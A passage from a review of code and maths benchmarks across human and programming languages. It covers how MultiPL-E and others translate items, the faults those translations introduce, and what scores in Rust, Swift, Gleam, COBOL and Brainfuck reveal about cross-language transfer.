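| Problems solved in only one language, over many attempts | Almost all in the language the model handles better | Some reliably solved only in the weaker language |
| Gaps in different topics, such as algebra and geometry | Similar once the wording is equally difficult | Larger in topics that are rare in the target language's texts |
| A new method taught only in English | Appears in Swahili wherever the model understands the question | Appears in Swahili weakly or not at all |
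| Reading and mathematics scores across languages | High and low in the same languages | Can be high in different languages |

Across the languages of *mmPISA-bench*, the correlation between reading and mathematics scores was only 0.21 for Claude and −0.32 for GPT, which doesn't favor a simple shared skill. But random variation can hide a real relationship if a model's scores are nearly the same in every language. Reading long passages may also require abilities that a short word problem does not.

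Yang and colleagues' results are relevant to the third comparison. Training in English also improved performance in the other languages, but the gains were smallest in some of the languages where the model was weakest. A proper test would require teaching a model a skill it did not have in any language beforehand.

*PluraMath* tested whether models scored higher when asked to reason in English, or when given problems machine-translated back into a high-resource language. Neither change improved scores much. A good translation should clearly help whether models store mathematics once for all languages or separately for each, so the result reveals little about how they store it. The machine translations may have lost details, and the tight limit on reply length remained whatever the language. *PluraMath* also found that models' scores depended more on how well they followed instructions than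 on how well they translated.

There is some direct evidence that a model can have a skill it struggles to use in some languages. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites research in which adjusting a model's internal activity while it was running improved transfer between languages. Because this changed none of the model's parameters, the improvement can't have come from new knowledge. If such a model scores low on a math benchmark translated into Swahili, the score correctly predicts how well it will do math for Swahili speakers today, but underestimates the mathematics it has learned.

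## Rewriting coding problems for other programming languages

Coding problems are easier to translate than word problems. Apart from a few technical words, the description stays in English, so only the function's signature (its name, its inputs and the kind of result it returns), the examples and the unit tests need rewriting. The examples and tests consist mostly of numbers, text and lists, which nearly every programming language has, so a program can rewrite them by fixed rules. Running the tests then shows whether a solution is correct, so grading doesn't require interpreting a written answer such as "2.000", which means two in some human languages and two thousand in others.

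Fixed translation rules prevent mistakes such as a dropped "not", but they can still make a problem harder, easier or impossible in the new language.

### How MultiPL-E translates an item

For MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues wrote 18 small compilers, programs that convert code from one language into another. All of them start from Python. They handle only the lines around the missing solution, so a typical one has about 200 lines, from 38 for Racket to 479 for Swift. Each compiler can translate four parts of an item:

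1. The signature, rewritten in the syntax of the new language.
2. The unit tests. The compiler converts each input and expected result, working its way into lists that contain other lists.
3. The description. A table of terms replaces Python's vocabulary, so a "list" becomes a "vector" in C++ or Rust. Perl has no separate values for true and false, so "return True" becomes "return 1". The word "integer" stays, because it usually has its mathematical meaning.
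4. The types, which say what kind of value each input and result is. Python programmers may leave them out, but languages such as Java and Rust require them. Most HumanEval items include types, and the researchers added the rest. MBPP has none, so the compiler works them out from the tests. If a test passes in [1, 2, 3], the input is a list of integers.

For MBPP, Cassano and colleagues also replaced the tests in the original prompts with a function signature, because the same tests are used to grade the solution.

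HumanEval's item 136 asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list. With a shorter name and description than the original, it looks like this in Python:

```python
def lsi(lst: List[int]) -> Tuple[Optional[int], Optional[int]]:
    """Return a tuple (a, b): a is the largest negative integer in
    the list, b the smallest positive one. Use None if there is none.
    >>> lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
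    (None, 1)
    """
```

assert lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
assert lsi([1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]) == (-2, 1)
```

A tuple is a fixed group of values in order, and `Optional[int]` means either an integer or `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Applying MultiPL-E's rules by hand gives this Rust version:

```rust
/// Return a tuple (a, b): a is the largest negative integer in
/// the vector, b the smallest positive one. Use None if there is none.
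/// >>> lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
/// (None, Some(1))
fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {

assert_eq!(lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
assert_eq!(lsi(vec![1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]), (Some(-2), Some(1)));
```

In Rust, an integer that may be missing has the type `Option` and is either `None` or a number wrapped in `Some`, so the compiler that translates the problem has to turn every 1 in the expected results into `Some(1)`.

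The two versions have the same content and the same correct answers, but the Rust one is arguably easier. In Python, `max` raises an error if the list is empty, so the programmer has to treat a list without negative numbers separately. In one solution that Cassano and colleagues print, OpenAI's Codex model replaced the empty list with `None`, called `max` on `None`, and failed two of the three tests shown. Rust's `max` returns `None` when there is nothing to compare, so this case needs no separate treatment.

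Other translators have also made mistakes with this item. In the Rust part of HumanEvalPack, another multilingual version of HumanEval, the description asks for `None`, but the signature returns `Vec<i32>`, a vector of integers that cannot contain `None`. ReuvenP reported the mismatch on a discussion page, in *Is the signature in Rust/136 correct?*, after ChatGPT repeatedly "failed" the item and objected to the signature.

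### Where the languages do not match

Several of Python's features have no exact counterpart elsewhere. The table gives some of MultiPL-E's solutions:

| In Python | Target language | In the translated item |
|---|---|---|
| A tuple such as (−2, 1) | JavaScript | An array, because JavaScript has no standard tuple |
| A number that may be missing | Rust | `None` or `Some(n)` |
| A list | R | A vector if all elements are of the same kind, otherwise an R list |
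| A list | Bash | Text with spaces between the elements |
| `==` between two lists | JavaScript | An equality function from a testing library |
| A value of type `Any` | Rust | No item |

R's lists could represent Python's lists exactly, but R programmers use vectors far more often. The compiler therefore uses vectors where it can, so that the translated problem resembles the R code in a model's training data.

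Every test depends on an equality check. Python's `==` compares two lists element by element, which programmers call deep equality. In JavaScript, `[1, 2] === [1, 2]` is false because `===` checks whether both sides are the same object in memory. A test that used `===` would fail every correct solution that returns an array.

`Any` tells Python that a value may be of any kind, and Rust has no ordinary type for that. Five HumanEval items use `Any` or similar types, and the compilers for most strictly typed languages leave them out. Three more items are missing in every language because their prompts contain Python helper functions. So a benchmark of 164 items has at most 161 in translation and fewer in some languages, and an evaluator who wants an exact language gap should count only the items that both languages have. The method also needs target languages with counterparts for Python's main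 types, which excludes SQL and most languages designed to be awkward. (Having programs read and print plain text avoids the problem of types altogether.)

Even choices that leave the task unchanged can affect scores. Perl functions receive their inputs as one unnamed list, so the compiler that translates the problems adds lines that name them. Without those lines, Codex's score in Perl fell by 8 points. Changing the comment style raised its score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP.

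Cassano and colleagues also tested how much each part of the translation contributes. Replacing Python's terms in the description had a small but statistically significant effect. Translating the examples from Python's notation into the target language's made no significant difference, but removing them clearly hurt performance.

### What Codex could do in 2022

Cassano and colleagues tested three models, of which Codex was by far the best. On HumanEval, it solved 45.9% of the Python problems on the first attempt and 2.3 points more of the JavaScript ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript also did not differ significantly from its Python score. Codex generally did better in widely used languages, but Lua, with 0.2% of GitHub activity, ranked ninth. In Racket, it often produced Markdown instead of code, perhaps because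 Racket files begin with `#lang racket`, which looks like a Markdown heading.

On MBPP, by contrast, Codex solved 60.3% of the Python problems and significantly fewer in every other language. Cassano and colleagues suggest that the lack of examples in MBPP's prompts may explain some of the low scores, since removing the examples from HumanEval's prompts had lowered scores in many of the same languages.

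The researchers could not see Codex's training data and considered whether it had memorized HumanEval's Python solutions. They thought any memorization had little effect, because Codex did equally well in languages with no published solutions. That argument is weak because a model that remembers a short Python solution can probably rewrite it in JavaScript, much as the models trained on Arabic test questions improved on the English originals.

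According to the project's release notes, as copied by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, faults in the translated prompts and tests had also lowered the early scores of several typed languages. A later version fixed these faults, which raised Java's score on HumanEval by about 2%.

### Translating by hand

MultiPL-E's compilers don't write solutions in the target language, so the translation process doesn't show that a translated item is solvable. Programmers who translate by hand can check this by writing a solution and running it. In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) created HumanEval-X by rewriting the prompt, solution and tests of all 164 HumanEval items by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. They also followed each language's conventions, for example by naming a function `largestInteger` in Java and `largest_integer` in C++.

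*Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (Tao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines hand-written solutions with automatic tests in PolyHumanEval, which covers 14 languages. Colleagues reviewed the 2,296 solutions, each of which had to pass every test. A program generates the test code for each language from a single description of the item's types, inputs and expected results. Nobody can write a passing solution for an item that translation has made impossible, so such faults are found before any model is evaluated.

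With solutions in every language, researchers can also give a model a working program and ask for the same program in another language. The model then doesn't need to find an algorithm, only to read one language and write the other. Tao and colleagues included StarCoderBase, a model with 15 billion parameters whose training data contained no Swift. It turned 80.5% of the Swift solutions into working Python but only 34.2% of the Python solutions into working Swift. It could read Swift, probably because Swift resembles languages it knew, but could not write it reliably. The prompt included two examples, which may have helped a little in both directions. A model may therefore score low on Swift problems because it has trouble writing Swift, even when it understands the algorithm.

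Translating by hand limits how many languages a benchmark can cover. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (Yuki, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanEval-X++, which extends the hand-made set by rule. It combines hand-written solutions in six languages with signatures and tests in 25 languages, created using MultiPL-E's rules. The model is given a solution and the new signature, with no English description. The researchers leave out items that the rules can't convert, so the number of items varies by target language. There were 158 for translation from C++ to Julia.

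Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B translated 75.2% of the programs correctly into the nine most popular languages, 51.7% into the middle seven and 31.8% into the nine rarest. These figures probably don't measure only how well the model knows each language. Its average was 29.9% in Ruby, one of the popular languages, and 9.2% in Perl, but after 100 steps of reinforcement learning these rose to 86.8% and 67.8%. The model probably learned to continue from the given signature in the form the tests require, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it Ruby. In one example, the untrained model had left out the `end` that closes a Julia function. Compilation errors fell from 4,222 to 2,538, a reduction equal to more than half of the increase in successful translations.

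The researchers had used MultiPL-E's rules to make both the training data and the benchmark, which would favor this kind of improvement. On CodeScope, an independent test of code translation, the same training raised the model's score by only 2 points, from 26.8% to 28.8%, compared with 13.6 points on HumanEval-X++. Both gains are for the model without a reasoning trace. Part of the original gap between popular and rare languages on HumanEval-X++ may come from the format of the items.

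### Python habits in other languages

An item first written for Python may contain assumptions that a Python programmer wouldn't notice. HumanEval's item 103 has three. The function averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and returns it in binary, or returns −1 if n is larger than m. Python allows a function to return text in one case and a number in another, and its `bin` function puts "0b" in front of a binary number. Its `round` function also rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 996.5 becomes 996, whereas the standard rounding functions of C++, JavaScript and Swift make it 997.

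All three habits remain in the C++ version. The copy of the translated items in Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets* has a specially generated C++ type that can hold either text or a number. The tests require the "0b", and for the inputs 996 and 997 the correct output is 0b1111100100, which is 996, so a C++ solution that rounds in the usual way fails.

Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025), in *SwiftEval*, found the same rounding problem in Swift. MultiPL-E's Swift version of HumanEval includes eight items that no model solved in their experiments. One cause was an input named `operator`, which is a reserved word in Swift. About 10% of the translated MBPP items had serious faults involving tuples. One asks for a function that turns a list of any length into a tuple, which is impossible in Swift because a tuple's length is fixed in advance. They also criticize HumanEval-XL, a benchmark with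 12 programming languages, because 27% of its Swift items accept inputs of type `AnyHashable`, which can hold almost any value. A Swift programmer would normally specify the type.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with some of these habits in HumanEval-X by changing the tests. Their Java items expect binary numbers without the prefix, and the expected results follow each language's own rounding. This is fairer to a Java programmer, but versions of the same problem then have different correct answers. MultiPL-E keeps the answers the same but makes the task less natural. For rounding, the best solution would be to state the rule in the problem description, since "round halves to the nearest even number" means the same in every language.

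If all eight unsolved Swift items are impossible, they lower the highest possible HumanEval score in Swift by about 5 points (8 of 161 items). That is too little to explain the large gaps between weak models' Python and Swift scores, but it could explain the entire gap for a strong model that solves nearly everything in Python.

A harder criticism is that some translated problems are solvable but not typical of the target language. Python's signatures don't show whether a function will change a list or only read it, so MultiPL-E always gives a Rust function ownership of the list, where a Rust programmer would often only lend it. Short functions on numbers and lists also don't test much of the work for which people choose Rust or Swift. Cassano and colleagues regard this as the main threat to their results, because programmers use scripting languages and systems languages for very different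 tasks.

Petrukha and colleagues wrote 28 new problems that use Swift's own features, such as finding information about files or building a cache with a maximum size. GPT-4o scored 90.3% on HumanEval in Python and 88.9% on the new problems, while Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct 7B's score fell from 88.4% to 40.0%. In about 85% of all failures, the program did not compile.

The 48-point drop can't show how much of the difference comes from the language, because the problems are different too. The smaller models may also have memorized parts of HumanEval, as Petrukha and colleagues suspect. The reported margins of error, at most 4.1 points, are too narrow. They are about what 560 independent attempts would give, but each model made 20 attempts at each of 28 problems, and attempts at the same problem aren't independent. If a model solves each problem either nearly always or nearly never, the margin for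 a score near 50% is about 18 points. The results are still good evidence that small models are weaker at real Swift than their Python scores suggest.

### Different problems in each language

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 3,920 problems, about 200 in each of 20 languages, and was built without human annotators. A language model turned code from GitHub into a complete solution and wrote test inputs. The researchers ran the solution to get the correct outputs, and the model then wrote the problem. Fourteen of the languages had too little varied material, so the researchers had unused problems translated from other languages, for example from Java into Kotlin. These translations are not parallel items, because the originals are not in the benchmark.

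To remove easy problems, the researchers had a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each one ten times, and discarded those it solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

Claude Opus 4, the best model they tested, scored 40.3% in Python, 28.1% in PHP and 80.3% in Elixir, a much less common language. These scores don't mean that it programs twice as well in Elixir as in Python. Chou and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the gap, which is that the weak model used to filter out easy problems is worse at rare languages, so some easy problems it fails stay in the benchmark.

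An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that there are 100 easy and 100 hard problems in each language, and that a strong model solves 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones in both. The weak model solves an easy problem 97% of the time in Python and 70% of the time in Elixir, and it never solves a hard one ten times in a row. The shares of easy problems that the filter removes are

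> Python: 0.97¹⁰ = 74%  
> Elixir: 0.70¹⁰ = 3%

About 26 easy problems remain in Python and 97 in Elixir. As a result, the strong model's expected scores are 51% in Python and 67% in Elixir, even though it is equally good at both languages.

The filter is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small model, scored 35.4% in Elixir and 12.2% in Python, but only 1.0% in Rust, so the Elixir problems may have been easier from the start. Faulty problems may also lower some scores. While 97.5% of the Elixir problems were solved by at least one model, nearly half of the PHP problems were solved by none. Some of those may be very hard, and others may have tests that don't match the description, since only another model had checked the problems.

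Ranking languages by these scores therefore mixes a model's ability with the difficulty and quality of each problem set. Comparing two models on the same problems avoids this. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 were almost equal in Python, at 40.3% and 40.8%, but scored 68.9% and 53.1% in Racket. That gap of nearly 16 points is evidence that o3 is weaker than Claude Opus 4 in Racket.

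## Coding scores in common and rare programming languages

AutoCodeBench has different problems in each language, so its scores can't show whether a model programs better in Elixir than in Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving models the same contest problems in twelve languages. It extends LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems but grades only Python programs, to C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, PHP, Ruby, Rust, Scala and TypeScript.

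### One set of tests for twelve languages

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three contest websites. Two of them, AtCoder and Codeforces, already ask for a complete program that reads its input as text and prints the answer. Such a test works in any language. The third, LeetCode, asks for a Python function, and MultiPL-E's method would need new rules for every language to convert the function's signature and tests. Ivanova and colleagues instead turn the inputs into lines of text. In one LeetCode problem, the function receives a list of enemies' energies, [3, 2, 2], and the player's own energy, 2. The converted program reads

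```
3 2 2
2
```

and has to print 3. If the input is a table of numbers, an extra first line gives the number of rows. There are no types left to translate, so a Rust program and a Python program face exactly the same hidden tests. Ivanova and colleagues read through about 500 problems and found none that depended on the features of one language, probably because the contest sites accept many languages and their authors avoid such features.

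The drawback is that reading the input becomes part of the task. Python can read a list of numbers in one short line, while Java and Go need several, and a model can get the method right but still fail to read the input correctly. The conversion may also have made the Python problems slightly harder. Ivanova and colleagues compared their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores in 17 cases. Theirs were lower in 16 of them, and 3.2 points lower on average across all 17. They regard this as ordinary variation between test runs, but such variation would rarely make so many of the scores lower.

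### Scores in 2025

The researchers tested 24 openly available models, each of which attempted every problem from February to May 2025 ten times. The scores change in steps of 1/131, so this set must contain 131 problems. The table gives the average percentage solved at the first attempt for five of the models. "Medium" is a setting for how long GPT-OSS reasons before it answers.

| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | C# | Scala | All twelve |
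|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 66.5 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 |

Ten runs remove most of the randomness in the models' answers, but the scores still depend on which 131 problems the set contains. By Miller's formula, a score of 70% on 131 problems has a standard error of at most 4 points, so the margin of error for the difference between two languages is at most about 11 points, and smaller in a paired comparison. Qwen3-235B's 26-point drop from Python to Rust is far outside that margin, but GPT-OSS-120B's 0.6-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

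A ranking by Python scores can mislead someone who needs another language. Qwen3-235B beats DeepSeek-R1 by 7.7 points in Python but trails it by 15.4 in Rust.

Averaged over all the models, scores are highest in Python (48%), followed by Java and C++ (about 44%), and lowest in Scala (under 29%). The five models with the highest averages all scored 1 to 2 points higher in C++ than in Python, so Ivanova and colleagues' conclusion that Python is consistently the best language doesn't hold for the strongest models. Python's lead comes from weaker models, especially a few that do very badly in other languages.

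### Models that learned mostly Python

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, from the chip company Nvidia, is the clearest example of overfitting to Python, meaning that its training improved its Python far more than its programming in general. It averages 18.9% over the other eleven languages. Ivanova and colleagues write that it and a sister model, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron, exceed 60% in Python and stay below 30% elsewhere. That slightly exaggerates the contrast, because OpenReasoning solved 44.2% of problems in C++ and 40.8% in Java, and the sister model solved 56.0% in Python under the main test settings. Even so, Seed-Coder-8B, a much smaller model that solves only a third as many Python problems, beats OpenReasoning in Rust by 19 points.

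Ivanova and colleagues attribute the collapse to training that did not explicitly cover several programming languages. Distillation seems to have a similar effect, as it did with human languages on PolyMath. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 3 points lower in Rust than in Python, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from an earlier R1 scored 41.8% in Python and 3.7% in Rust.

A model that solves 64% of the problems in Python must know the methods that those problems need. The question is why it can't use them in Rust. Part of the answer comes from counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. On this measure OpenReasoning solved 84.0% of the problems in Python and 76.3% in C++, so it can usually produce a working C++ program but does so unreliably. In Rust it reached only 18.3%. (As with MathMist's three attempts, the extra attempts themselves narrow the gaps.)

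The types of error support the same conclusion. Programs that run but print a wrong answer are the most common failure in every language and for every model, but they don't explain a gap between languages, because a model that picks a bad method fails in Python too. The failures that become more common outside Python are programs that don't compile, mainly in C++, Java, Rust and Go, and programs that crash while running, mainly in Java, C# and Go. Ivanova and colleagues link many of the crashes to reading the input.

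Results from GPT-OSS-120B give some evidence that the stronger models work out a method separately from the language they write it in. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, its score rose by 15.1 points in Python, 14.5 in Rust, and between 11.6 and 18.1 in every language. If the extra reasoning had mostly improved its Python, the other languages should have gained much less.

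### Old compilers and time limits

Some of these gaps may come from how the programs were run. Every program had six seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per test, whatever its language. A uniform time limit is hardest on slow languages such as Python and Ruby, so it can't be why Python comes out ahead. Programs in Java, Rust and Go ran out of time noticeably more often, even though these languages are much faster. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to inefficient solutions.

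Compiler versions are a more serious concern, and the paper gives two lists that disagree. The description of the experiment lists .NET 8 for C# and version 21 for Java. An appendix lists version 8 for Java, Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016, and Mono 6.12, an older system for running C#. If the appendix is right, a model that wrote up-to-date C# or Scala could fail because the compiler didn't support a newer feature. For example, contest solutions often use a priority queue (a list that always returns its smallest element first), which .NET has included since 2021 but Mono 6.12 lacks.

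GPT-OSS-120B's scores fit this explanation well. It scored 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala, but at least 66% in each of the other ten languages. The 20-billion-parameter version is also weakest in C# and Scala. With ten attempts, GPT-OSS-120B solved 84.0% of the problems in both languages, against 87.0% in Python, a difference of only four problems. So it can solve almost as many problems in C# and Scala as in Python, but more of its individual attempts fail. Occasional use of a modern language feature would explain this. But the explanation is not certain, because DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well in Scala as in Python, and GPT-OSS-120B did very well in Java, where the tools may also have been old.

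Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. On the full set of 1,055 problems, it solved 38.7% and 5.7%. Weak knowledge of JavaScript is unlikely to explain the gap, because TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, and nearly every JavaScript program is also acceptable TypeScript. The TypeScript programs ran in Deno and the JavaScript programs in Node.js, and the model's code may have read its input in a way that only one of them supported.

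An evaluator could easily test for such faults by running known-correct solutions in every language, as Tao and colleagues did for PolyHumanEval, or by recompiling the models' programs with current tools. Until someone does this, GPT-OSS-120B's 14-to-17-point gaps in C# and Scala are weak evidence about the model. Qwen3-235B's gaps in Rust and Ruby are much better evidence, because GPT-OSS-120B solved about 70% of the same problems in those environments.

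### Contamination in different languages

Multi-LCB keeps the date of each problem, so Ivanova and colleagues could compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. The ten best models scored higher on older problems, and their monthly scores dropped around their cutoffs. The researchers see this as evidence of contamination, which they say differs by programming language.

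The second claim is much weaker. If a model had memorized mainly Python solutions, its score on recent problems should fall more in Python than in other languages. Qwen3-235B scored 85.6% in Python on the full set and 74.0% on the recent problems, a fall of 11.6 points. Its score fell by 11.1 points in Rust, 3.3 in Go and 15.6 in Ruby. Leaked Ruby solutions are surely rarer than leaked Python ones, so these differences probably have another cause. In an appendix, Ivanova and colleagues describe the decline as universal across languages, with the best models falling from about 80% to 60%, and suggest that the contest problems may also have become harder. However, models could produce the same pattern by rewriting memorized Python solutions in other languages.

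The dates also don't guarantee that the recent problems were new to every model. The paper gives August 5, 2025 as the end of GPT-OSS's training data. That is the day OpenAI released the model, and it is later than the dates of all 131 problems.

### Languages with almost no training data

All twelve languages in Multi-LCB have a great deal of public code. Models have seen almost no code in some other languages, because those languages are very new or private to one company. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) studies two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam had its first stable version in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler came out in December 2024. Both stand in for the in-house languages of companies that would like an AI assistant but can't buy one.

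They began with MultiPL-E's versions of HumanEval and MBPP. They dropped 6 of 161 HumanEval problems and 27 of 399 MBPP problems as too specific to Python, then dropped those missing from some of the languages, which left 154 and 355. They built a harder set, McEval-Hard, from 385 problems rated hard in the 40 languages of another benchmark, McEval. They removed 35 without tests, 87 duplicates and another 36 that were tied to one language. The remaining 227 exist in all nine languages of the study.

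ChatGPT drafted the Gleam and MoonBit versions, and two of the researchers corrected them. Terms need care in translation because a Python list is called an array in MoonBit, and a Python array is a "FixedArray". The draft tests needed major repairs because ChatGPT barely knew either language. Gleam's creator then checked a random sample of 50 items, found no major errors, and mostly suggested better style. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 6% of the items had serious faults, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. MoonBit's creators did no comparable check.

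Giagnorio and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The table gives the range of their scores on McEval-Hard with one attempt per problem:

| Languages | Public GitHub repositories per language | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

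The models had seen even less Gleam and MoonBit code than the repository counts suggest, because the counts are from July 2025. Before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models, GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit repositories.

A model that solves most of these problems in Python and none in Gleam still knows the algorithms but can't write Gleam. This is the clearest case so far of a score falling because the model can't express its solution. The remedies are informative because they teach the language without teaching the problems.

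Giagnorio and colleagues tried four methods. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, added relevant passages from the language's documentation to the prompt, fine-tuned models that already follow instructions, and continued pre-training base models on more raw code. The code came from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories. To keep benchmark solutions out of this code, the researchers removed every file containing a function with the same name as one in the benchmarks, then searched the remaining files for runs of eight words or symbols that matched the benchmarks.

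Further pre-training worked best, raising the McEval-Hard score to about 15%. But a base model only continues text, and further pre-training of a model that follows instructions damages that ability. The researchers therefore combined two models with simple arithmetic on their parameters:

> combined model = base model after reading Gleam + (instruction-following model − original base model)

The term in brackets is the change that instruction training made to each parameter. Adding it to the model trained on Gleam restores that model's ability to follow instructions without repeating the instruction training. The combined models solved more than 25% of the hard problems.

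Training on a modest amount of raw code, with the solutions to the test problems removed, raised the models' scores on a hard benchmark from almost zero to a quarter. Most of the problem-solving skill must have come from other languages, since a few thousand repositories are very unlikely to have taught it from scratch. The scores are still well below those in Python and Java and slightly below the lowest scores in languages such as Racket, so transfer depends on learning the target language much better than the models did here. EsoLang-Bench goes further by testing models in esoteric languages, which look nothing like Python.

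### Translating the training data

When little code exists in a rare language, researchers can make more of it by translating Python. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, did this with a method called MultiPL-T. It reuses the compilers they had written for MultiPL-E:

1. A model writes unit tests for Python functions taken from public code. Functions with faulty tests, or with tests that exercise too little of the code, drop out.
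2. The model translates each remaining function into the rare language, making several attempts.
3. A compiler translates the tests by fixed rules, and only the translations that pass them go into the training data.

The last step, running the tests, matters most because most models of 2023 wrote poor Racket and many of the translations were wrong. The tests remove the obviously wrong ones without anybody having to read Racket. Cassano and colleagues used the remaining translations to train StarCoderBase and Code Llama further in Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket. The trained models did better than other fine-tuned versions of the same two models, and the method worked better than training for longer. One reason for caution is that the team used its own rules to produce both the tests in the training data and the benchmark, so a model could score higher by getting used to the form of the tests.

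The method also needs a model that can already write some correct code in the target language. If one Racket translation in five passes the filter, plenty of training data remains, but a model that writes almost no valid Gleam leaves almost none. Training for a language like Gleam therefore has to start with real code written by people.

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for programs that pass tests has the same limit. But it doesn't require stored correct solutions in the rare language, and if the programs read and print plain text, the tests don't need translating either. As with MultiPL-T, some of the gain may only reflect the form of the tests, since the gain Yuki and colleagues achieved was much smaller on an independent benchmark.

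### A database in twenty languages

These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on short problems. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026, describes MultiLangBench, a test of much larger work. A model has to build a database engine from scratch that is compatible with SQLite, a small database program found on nearly every phone. It repeats the job in each of 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. OpenAI chose the subject after developers and business customers complained that coding models were often weak in such languages. COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems, and Fortran is common in weather forecasting and in safety analysis for nuclear reactors.

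GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests in MultiLangBench, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*. This is a large advance over the 2025 models that could barely write a short contest program in Rust. The score also means something different from one on Multi-LCB, which counts a program as a failure if it fails one test. MultiLangBench measures the share of tests passed, so a database with several broken features can still score 87%. The model may also be much weaker in a few languages than the average suggests. A model with a perfect score in 17 of the 20 languages could average only 16% in the other three and still reach 87.4% overall.

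MultiLangBench is useful for measuring transfer because the task is the same in every language, but it has only one task. Its tests are not independent, because one mistake in reading the database file could fail hundreds of them, so a difference between COBOL and OCaml might come from one bug and disappear in a second attempt. SQLite's C source code is also public, and a model that has memorized its design may be translating a known program into COBOL more than designing a new one. And since OpenAI worked specifically on these languages, a high COBOL score shows that the model can write COBOL, but not how much of that skill came from Python or C rather than from additional COBOL training.

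In OpenAI's other evaluation, a model has to move an existing COBOL program into another language without changing its behavior. The model has to read COBOL but not write it, which should be easier, since StarCoderBase could read Swift much better than it could write it. But OpenAI points out that in real migrations, the documentation may be incomplete, the original programmers may have left, and some of a bank's business rules may exist only in the code.

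## Esoteric programming languages as a test of general coding skill

Esoteric languages are invented as jokes, puzzles or experiments, unlike Gleam and COBOL, which are rare but were designed for practical use. Hardly anyone works in esoteric languages, so little code in them exists, and AI companies have no commercial reason to train models on them. This makes them attractive for testing transfer, because a model has to rely mostly on the rules of the language and on what it has learned from other languages.

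In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on coding problems in esoteric programming languages, and the models failed almost completely. Three months later, the two researchers and a colleague gave most of the same problems to models that could run their own code, and the best one solved 319 of 320.

### Eight symbols and a tape

The best-known esoteric language is Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993 to see how small a compiler could be. Its memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has only eight symbols:

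| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 |
| `,` | Read one character of input and store its code number in the cell |
| `.` | Print the character whose code number is in the cell |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the symbols in between as long as the current cell is not 0 |

One of the easy problems in the benchmark is to read two whole numbers and print their sum, so the input "5 7" should give 12. In Python this takes one line. Sharma and Chopra print this Brainfuck program as a model's first attempt:

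```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads a character into the first cell, moves right and reads another into the second. The loop then takes 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second is empty, and the last two symbols go back to the first cell and print the total. The addition works, but the program adds the wrong values because it uses character codes. The character "5" has code 53 and the space after it has code 32, so the program prints character 85, the letter U.

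A correct program has to skip the space, detect minus signs, convert characters to digits and print the result one digit at a time. It also has to spread each number over several cells, because one of the tests is 999 + 1 and a cell can't hold more than 255.

Brainfuck is nevertheless Turing-complete, so with enough memory and time it can carry out any computation that other programming languages can. Every problem in the benchmark therefore stays solvable, unlike the MBPP item that became impossible in Swift. But solutions can be long, and one correct program for the sum of two numbers has 24,500 characters.

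### The first result

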